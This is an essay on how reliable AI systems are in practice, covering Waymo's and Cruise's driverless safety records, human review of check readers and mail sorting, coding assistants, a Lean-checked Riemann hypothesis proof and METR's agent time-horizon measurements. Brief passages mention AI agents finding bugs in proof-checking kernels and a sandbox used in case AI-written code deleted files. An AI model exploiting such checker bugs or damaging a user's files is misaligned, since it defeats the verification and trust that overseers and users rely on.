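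In 2016, Waymo's test drivers took control from the software 124 times in about 636,000 miles, or once every 5,100 miles, according to reports filed with California. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. From 2021 to 2024, its cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police.

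| Driver | Period | What counts as a failure | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaMP | 1995 | Human takeover | 6 |
| Google's test cars | 2016 | Takeover reported to California | 5,100 |
| Waymo's driverless cars | 2021–2024 | Crash a person would report to police | 780,000 |
| American drivers | 2022 | Crash reported to police | 300,000 |

Reliability improved by about five nines from the first row to the third, over roughly 27 years, or about one nine every five years. This comparison overstates the improvement because the first two rows are based on takeovers and the third on crashes, but it also understates it because Waymo's cars were driving in cities.

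### What closed the gap

Much of the progress came from better machine learning, especially in recognizing pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. But Waymo also made the problem easier by mapping a city's streets in detail before offering rides there, including lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. The car then doesn't have to work out from scratch which light applies to which lane. Waymo can also refuse trips outside the mapped area, so it chooses its own operating domain.

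Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, so one type of sensor can often make up for another's weakness. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists this first and argues that cameras alone aren't enough.

Simulation let Waymo test its software in dangerous situations. In one study, engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids typical human mistakes, such as speeding through a red light. The study can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the crashes all came from human driving.

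Waymo employs remote assistants for cases the software can't settle. For example, when the software can't determine which lane is open, the car can send its camera images to a person, who answers the question or suggests a path. The software still does the driving, since a worker hundreds of miles away couldn't brake in time to avoid a child. This works only if the car can detect that it needs help. Dickmanns reached a similar conclusion in 1995, when he wrote that his next system needed above all to detect its own errors.

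Waymo has also expanded in small steps. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Each step brought more experience of rare events. The fleet had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271 million by June, so it was driving about 4 million miles a week. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. An event that happens to such a driver once in a lifetime would happen to Waymo's fleet about five times a week.

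Most developers have nothing like these resources. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

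### Rare events on real streets

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. As it did so, it dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet. When Cruise recalled its cars to change the software, it estimated that such an accident would happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then, so no realistic amount of test driving would have been sure to reveal the fault.

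California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. The chief executive resigned, Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. It is unclear whether Cruise would have survived if it had been honest. Uber sold its self-driving unit less than three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

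Waymo's problems have been less violent. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind, and cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. A staff large enough for ordinary days can be far too small when the same unusual event affects hundreds of cars.

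In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district recorded about twenty cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall, but the district reported further violations after the update.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with construction zones. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 several cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars to change their software, and gradually resumed from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's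 freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

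Construction zones have caused trouble for self-driving cars since the beginning. Dickmanns's 1995 list of needed improvements included color vision, which he called essential at construction sites because German crews paint yellow lines beside the usual white ones. Roadworks are common, but the problem is hard to fix with one update because nearly every site has a different arrangement of cones, signs and workers, and the map no longer matches the road.

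Waymo knew its cars had problems with school buses and construction zones and had strong reasons to fix them, but it still needed more than one attempt. These repeated failures also undermine the optimistic assumption in Bishop and Bloomfield's software reliability estimates that a team repairs each fault the first time it causes a failure.

### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had in the same places. In total, they had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. On the scale of nines, the cars were about three quarters of a nine better than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes, and more than one nine better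 at avoiding serious ones.

The result depends on how Waymo builds the human baseline:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and usually only one of them could be a Waymo, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
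3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense areas with more crashes.
4. It raises the number of human injury crashes, because about 32% of them never reach the police.

The last step, correcting for unreported crashes, is the easiest to dispute because nobody knows exactly how many there are in a given city. Without it, the baseline would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction to 74%. Waymo's method needs no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag, which are also down by 82%.

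The IIHS study is a useful check because insurers fund the institute and want accurate estimates of risk. Its researchers read the reports that companies file with the federal government and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the rest to the police. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate from 2021 to 2024 was 68% below the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% below. Results varied by city, with rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

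Some of the apparent benefit arises because robotaxis on their way to customers have nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved cars without passengers. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference.

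Jang's figures measure the severity of crashes, not their frequency, but they allow a rough adjustment. If every Waymo car had carried a passenger and the injury rate had risen in the same proportion, the company's 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they inflate have fallen just as much. Empty cars make Waymo's driving look somewhat better than it is, but they can't explain most of the reduction.

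The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and people in old cars. To account for car age, a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with human drivers in recent models and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Many passengers would care most about a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody has good mileage figures for them.

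MIT researcher Bryan Reimer pointed out in an interview with Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's frequent updates also weaken the evidence from older miles. The fleet is now large enough to overcome much of this problem for injury crashes. It drives about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 11. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would probably notice within weeks.

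Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause between three and four deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none over that distance about 12% of the time, so even a very good record wouldn't prove much. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman accused the company of "disingenuously messaging" that it was already saving lives. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week, and he estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. RAND calculated that showing this would take 275 million miles, which Waymo would drive in about 16 months at today's pace.

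In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know". That answer is right for deaths, freeways and every company except Waymo. But it seems too cautious for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, because the company's figures and the IIHS study agree closely there.

Crash statistics leave out a good deal. The cars that entered the Burlingame closure hit nobody, so they add nothing to the injury count, and neither do the cars that blocked intersections during the blackout. Waymo's comparison doesn't cover freeways or snow. A car can therefore have an excellent crash record and still have a fault that would eventually kill a road worker.

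Much of the remaining risk may lie outside the software. By Waymo's count, rear-end collisions make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

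### Tesla's bet on cameras

Tesla has tried to reach the same goal with cameras alone, without lidar or detailed city maps. It sells driver-assistance software to car owners, who must supervise it, and trains its neural networks on recordings from their cars. If this works, Tesla could offer driverless rides almost anywhere without preparing each city first. Karpathy, who used to lead the project, told Patel in 2025 that he considered Tesla's strategy the more scalable one.

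A car's owner is a very cheap human fallback, but only works as one while paying attention. IIHS warns that supervising an automated system is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much. In July 2026 it still said that the automated driving systems widely sold to the public need a driver to watch them at all times.

Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026. By then it had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Many of these were probably too minor for an ordinary driver to report. IIHS found that only 22% of crashes involving earlier driverless cars were serious enough for that. If the same share applied to Tesla, its crash rate would be close to the human average, but changes to the federal reporting rules in 2025 make that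 adjustment too generous to Tesla. Its rate was probably between one and five times the human average, even though most of the cars had an employee on board.

Newer cars and software may be much better. Outsiders can't tell, because as of July 2026 Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage. Until Tesla does the same, the number of its cars on the road is weak evidence that cameras alone are enough.

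### Is self-driving solved, and what limits its growth?

Karpathy thinks the job is far from done, partly because Waymo's fleet is small and its costs are high. He also suggested that by using remote workers, companies had moved the driver out of sight instead of removing him, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The blackout showed that the cars do depend on people, but there are far too few assistants for each car to have a hidden driver.

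Engineers grade automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can, but IIHS notes that none exists. Self-driving is a working product on mapped city streets in mild climates, but not yet on freeways, and nobody has shown that it would work on an icy mountain road.

The service is still growing quickly. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, ten times as many as in the spring of 2024. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week, but that is only about one in 16,000 of the miles Americans drive.

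On city streets, money and preparation seem to limit growth more than reliability does. Waymo has to buy expensive cars, build depots and map each new area. It raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026. Its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's profits or losses, so outsiders can't tell whether a ride covers its costs. Remote assistants' wages are unlikely to be the main cost, since there is only one assistant for every 43 cars.

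On freeways, a regulator did stop the service, but the underlying limit was reliability. The regulator acted because the cars kept making the same dangerous mistake, and Waymo also paused freeway rides in states that hadn't ordered it to.

Regulators also have to decide how much risk the public should accept while the technology improves. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes an argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying cancer would have killed people anyway. He finds this argument as compelling as the statistical case for driverless cars. The comparison is strongest for companies still testing on public roads without publishing their results. It is weaker for Waymo, because regulators approve drugs that harm some patients if the evidence shows they help many more.

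Robotaxis will need to become more reliable as their fleets grow. At its current crash rate and mileage, Waymo's fleet is in two or three injury crashes a week. With ten times as many cars, it would be in about 27. Human drivers would have about 150 over the same distance, but voters and regulators would see the 27. Keeping the weekly number where it is now would require cutting the crash rate to a tenth of its current level, which means adding another nine of reliability. Reimer thinks people will demand something like that, and told Sataua that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand.

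## How have AI products been shipped before they were fully reliable?

Most AI products don't have to be as reliable as a driverless taxi, which must be right nearly every time because nobody can review its steering before it takes effect. Companies have sold systems with error rates that would be unacceptable in a taxi, because a person or another program could catch the mistakes before they did much harm.

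### Refusing the doubtful cases

In the 1990s, banks paid operators to read the amount on each paper check and type it in. Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T built a machine to do part of this work. A bank estimated that such a machine would pay for itself once it read 50% of checks correctly, misread 1%, and rejected the other 49%. Operators still handled the rejected checks.

The check-reading software found the amount written in digits, cut it into possible characters, and used a neural network to score each one. It combined the scores into a probability for the most likely amount, and rejected the check if that probability was below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduced errors but increased rejections, so engineers could fix the error rate at 1% and measure how many checks the software rejected.

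On 646 machine-printed business checks, the system read 82% correctly, passed 17% to operators and misread 1%. An earlier system had read 68% of the same checks correctly and passed 31% to operators, also misreading 1%. Better recognition cut the operators' work almost in half without changing the measured error rate. But 1% of 646 is only six or seven checks, so the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%.

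The check reader was right about 98.8% of the time when it gave an answer, though it would have been right less than 90% of the time if it had been required to read every check. Banks began using it in June 1996, and within two years it was reading millions of checks a day.

METEO, the Canadian weather translator, had also passed difficult sentences to people, but it mostly had to detect unknown words or constructions, while the check reader needed a reliable estimate of its own accuracy. Passing uncertain cases to people works badly when a system assigns high confidence to its errors, as speech recognizers often do with unfamiliar names.

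### The people who read the mail

The US Postal Service built a much larger human fallback. When a machine couldn't read an address, the mail plant sent a picture of it to a remote encoding center. USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* explains that operators there typed in the address and sent it back to the plant, where machines finished the sorting.

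The first center opened in Salt Lake City in 1994. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind*, the Postal Service had 55 of them within three years, and their workers handled 19 billion images in 1997. NALC, the letter carriers' union, says the centers employed about 32,000 of these typists at one time.

USPS (2024) reports that its machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and can now read about 99%. Workers at remote encoding centers read the addresses that the machines couldn't. USPS closed most of these centers because the machines improved and people sent far fewer handwritten letters. Two were left after 2010, and only the one in Salt Lake City after 2014.

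Over about a quarter of a century, the share of addresses that machines couldn't read fell from just over half to 1%, a gain of less than two nines. The machines were useful to the Postal Service from the start, because every address they could read saved some typing.

The last part of the work has been hard to eliminate. The *Tribune* reported in 1994 that the Salt Lake City center was expected to run for ten years, but it celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in 2024. It still received about 2.3 million images a day, roughly 4% of the 1997 volume. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* puts the center's staff at more than 730. The center had also taken over the difficult jobs of the centers that closed, such as change-of-address mail.

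### When is review worth its cost?

Some companies have people review everything a system produces, and simple arithmetic shows when that makes sense. Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p*, a success is worth *V*, and a failure costs *C*. Without review, the average value of a task is

*p*·*V* − (1 − *p*)·*C*

If reviewing a task costs *K*, and the reviewer finds and repairs every error, the value is *V* − *K*. Subtracting one from the other shows that review is worthwhile when

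*K* < (1 − *p*)·(*V* + *C*)

For example, a shop might use a language model to answer refund requests. A correct answer is worth $10, a wrong one costs $100, and an employee can review and correct an answer for $2. If the model is right 95% of the time, unreviewed answers are worth $4.50 each on average and reviewed ones $8. At 99%, unreviewed answers are worth $8.90, so the shop should stop reviewing. The break-even point is about 98.2% accuracy.

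If a wrong answer costs $10,000, the break-even point rises to 99.98%. In general, when a failure costs much more than a success is worth, a tenfold increase in the cost of failure means the system must fail about a tenth as often before anyone should use it without review.

Having the model pass doubtful cases to the employee can be better than either option. If it matched the check reader's record of 82% right, 1% wrong and 17% passed on, each request would be worth $8.56 on average.

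The value of reviewed work, *V* − *K*, doesn't depend directly on *p*, so companies can sell very unreliable systems if review is cheap. In practice, *K* rises when there is more to repair. *K* also has to be lower than the cost of having a person do the whole job, a condition the Air Force's edited machine translations didn't meet in the 1960s.

### Coding assistants

Many programmers now review the work of coding assistants, which are language models that write and change software on request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. Many adopted the tools without trusting them. Dubach cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 46% said they did not trust AI output and 66% were frustrated by answers that were almost right.

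Early evidence suggested that reviewing AI-written code could use up all the time that coding tools saved. In 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Even afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

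The tools have improved since then, but measuring the benefit has become harder. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial completed tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for newly recruited developers was 4% less time. Both estimates probably understate the time saved. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers refused to work without AI, so the trial lost people who may have gained the most.

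In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. Researchers followed 802 of the company's developers, using records rather than opinions. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. The company nearly met its target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The gains were mostly in newer projects, with very little improvement in old ones.

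Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to read. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. So the cost of human review per change fell partly because people were reviewing less.

The company didn't have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes afterwards. This is good evidence that common faults didn't increase sharply, but weak evidence about rare ones like those Adams found at IBM, because the study covered only 28 months. The company also gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies could expect. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the wider research and found that it didn't yet support a simple conclusion about productivity.

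### A proof that a computer could check

Review is much more dependable when a program can do it by following fixed rules. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in a language called Lean.

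A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program called a kernel can check whether each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. Alpöge was frank about how loosely he had worked. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he was "yoloing a lot in there" and that most of the proof is probably unnecessary.

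None of that affects whether the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled its code and several independent kernels had accepted the proof. A 940-page proof by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared the same day as Alpöge's but had no such check. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), readers using AI reported problems in it within hours.

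If an AI's attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% success rate, 300 attempts give a 95% chance. A perfect checker would discard the failures, so an unreliable AI would need more computing time but wouldn't give a wrong final answer. Alpöge guided Claude's search for months rather than relying on blind attempts, but mistakes were harmless for the same reason.

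People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when all four numbers are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

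This was easy to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's mathematics library, but it can be much harder. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of a huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

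The kernel can also have bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents found several in 2026, and that Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, including one with its own computer-checked proof of consistency. Breitner, who supervised that work, knows of no AI that has exploited such a bug without being told to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). An error in the Riemann proof would now have to get past all of these kernels. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a version of only 76,000 lines has passed six kernels.

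### Where review fails

Human reviewers are much less dependable than a proof checker, especially when they trust the machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

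If reviewers catch only a share *d* of the errors, review is worthwhile when *K* < *d*·(1 − *p*)·(*V* + *C*). In the refund example, the employee has to catch only 36% of the errors to justify the $2 if the model is right 95% of the time, but 91% if it is right 98% of the time. Rarer errors are also harder to stay alert for. As a system improves, review can therefore stop catching enough errors to pay for itself while the remaining errors still do real damage.

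Automated review avoids human fatigue, but an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the work. For some tasks, proper review takes nearly as long as doing the job. For example, a lawyer checking that a brief describes twenty cases correctly has to read all twenty.

Review also has to happen before the damage, which is why Waymo's remote assistants can't prevent a sudden crash. A similar problem arises when a program sends money or deletes records before reporting it. Designers can often avoid this by making the first action reversible. When Anthropic sent Buzzard 13 million lines of AI-written Lean, he ran them in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, in case the code deleted his files.

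### Why did some products arrive early?

The table compares five products by the approximate time from an impressive demonstration to public or commercial use.

| Product | Wait | Cost of an uncaught error | Chance to catch errors first | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | 1 year (2021–2022) | Trivial to very high | Good | Open |
| Bank-check reader | 7 years (1989–1996) | Moderate | Good for doubtful checks | Narrow |
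| Driverless taxis | 25 years (1995–2020) | Up to a death | Almost none | Mapped streets |
| Web-page translation | 43 years (1954–1997) | Usually low | Poor | Open |
| General home robots | 16 years so far (since 2010) | Low to high | Poor | Open |

The chance to catch errors before they cause harm best fits the order in which AI products arrived. The range of requests a product accepts is a poor guide, since coding assistants accept almost any request and arrived before taxis confined to mapped streets, which took 25 years. The severity of failures doesn't explain the order well either, because it varied among the early products. A bad translation of a web page rarely hurts anyone, but a bug in a bank's software can be very expensive.

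Five products are too few to prove this, and the waits also had other causes. Translation programs and household robots failed at ordinary tasks for decades, so easier review would not have been enough to make them useful. Coding assistants benefited from decades of earlier work on language models.

Hospitals could use error-prone dictation software because the doctors knew what they had said and could correct the draft. Google Translate made fewer errors than the dictation software when it translated discharge instructions into Spanish, but a doctor who doesn't read Spanish can't spot the dangerous errors, and a patient who doesn't read English can't compare the translation with the original.

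## How quickly do an agent's errors add up over a long task?

An agent can take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work, so a mistake at step 12 may spoil everything that follows. The simplest model assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and that a single failure ruins the task. The agent then completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*^*n*. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

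| Steps the agent gets right | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine in an agent's per-step accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets it take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Raising accuracy from 99% to just 99.5% doubles the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing, from 69 to 138. Akshit Sinha and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that someone who tested only single steps would see a gain of half a percentage point and might conclude that progress had stalled.

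The model underestimates how often agents that correct their own mistakes will finish a task. If an agent catches nine errors in ten and retries those steps successfully, it leaves an error in only one step in 1,000 instead of one in 100, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

But an agent that has emailed the wrong customers can't take the emails back. Retrying also doesn't help with a step the agent can't do. If half of its errors are of that kind, it will complete at most 61% of 100-step tasks, however carefully it checks its work.

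### Measuring a task in human hours

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps. METR avoids this problem by measuring how long each task takes a human expert. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.
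2. Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). When *t* equals *h* this is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
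4. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, which is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people take, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

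In March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models then improved faster than the tests used to measure them. METR (2026) reported that it had 228 tasks by January 2026, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

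The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

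Most employers would want an agent that succeeds much more than half the time. METR also gives an 80% horizon, but nothing higher. It says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If one task in a hundred has a broken marking program, even a perfect agent would appear only 99% reliable.

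A separate METR analysis from March 2026 shows how much a few failures on easy tasks affect the results. The analyst changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which lowered the agent's estimated success rate on short tasks and raised it on long ones. Those failures had therefore inflated the 12-hour figure.

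METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. This is a reasonable guess about growth, but the 99% horizon could still be much shorter than the other two.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by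 the end of the year.

The one-week figure is rough. METR's March analysis found that about 80% of its researchers' time estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, was a little over an hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, extrapolated from other benchmark scores. However, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply a horizon more than a hundred times shorter.

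Models did worse when the new tasks required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software problems that no earlier public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

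This weakness probably affects recovery as well. An agent that writes software can run it, see an error message and try again. An agent that chooses the wrong question to investigate gets no error message and has to notice the mistake with the same judgment that led to it. An agent may therefore catch nine errors in ten on a coding task and far fewer on a research plan.

### A half-life for agents

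In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given that nothing has failed so far. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, as a radioactive substance decays over time. The agent's half-life is then its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

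This is the *p*^*n* model with minutes of human time in place of steps. It fits a picture in which a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all succeed, and agents rarely recover from mistakes. If this is right, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Toby Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

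A constant hazard rate didn't fit people as well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they should have completed only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possibility he raised was that METR had pooled testers of different ability. The weaker testers would fail early, so the successes on long tasks would come mostly from strong ones.

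### Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard formula in survival analysis that allows the hazard rate to change during a task. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1. When *k* is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

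The result persuaded Ord, who wrote on 4 February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

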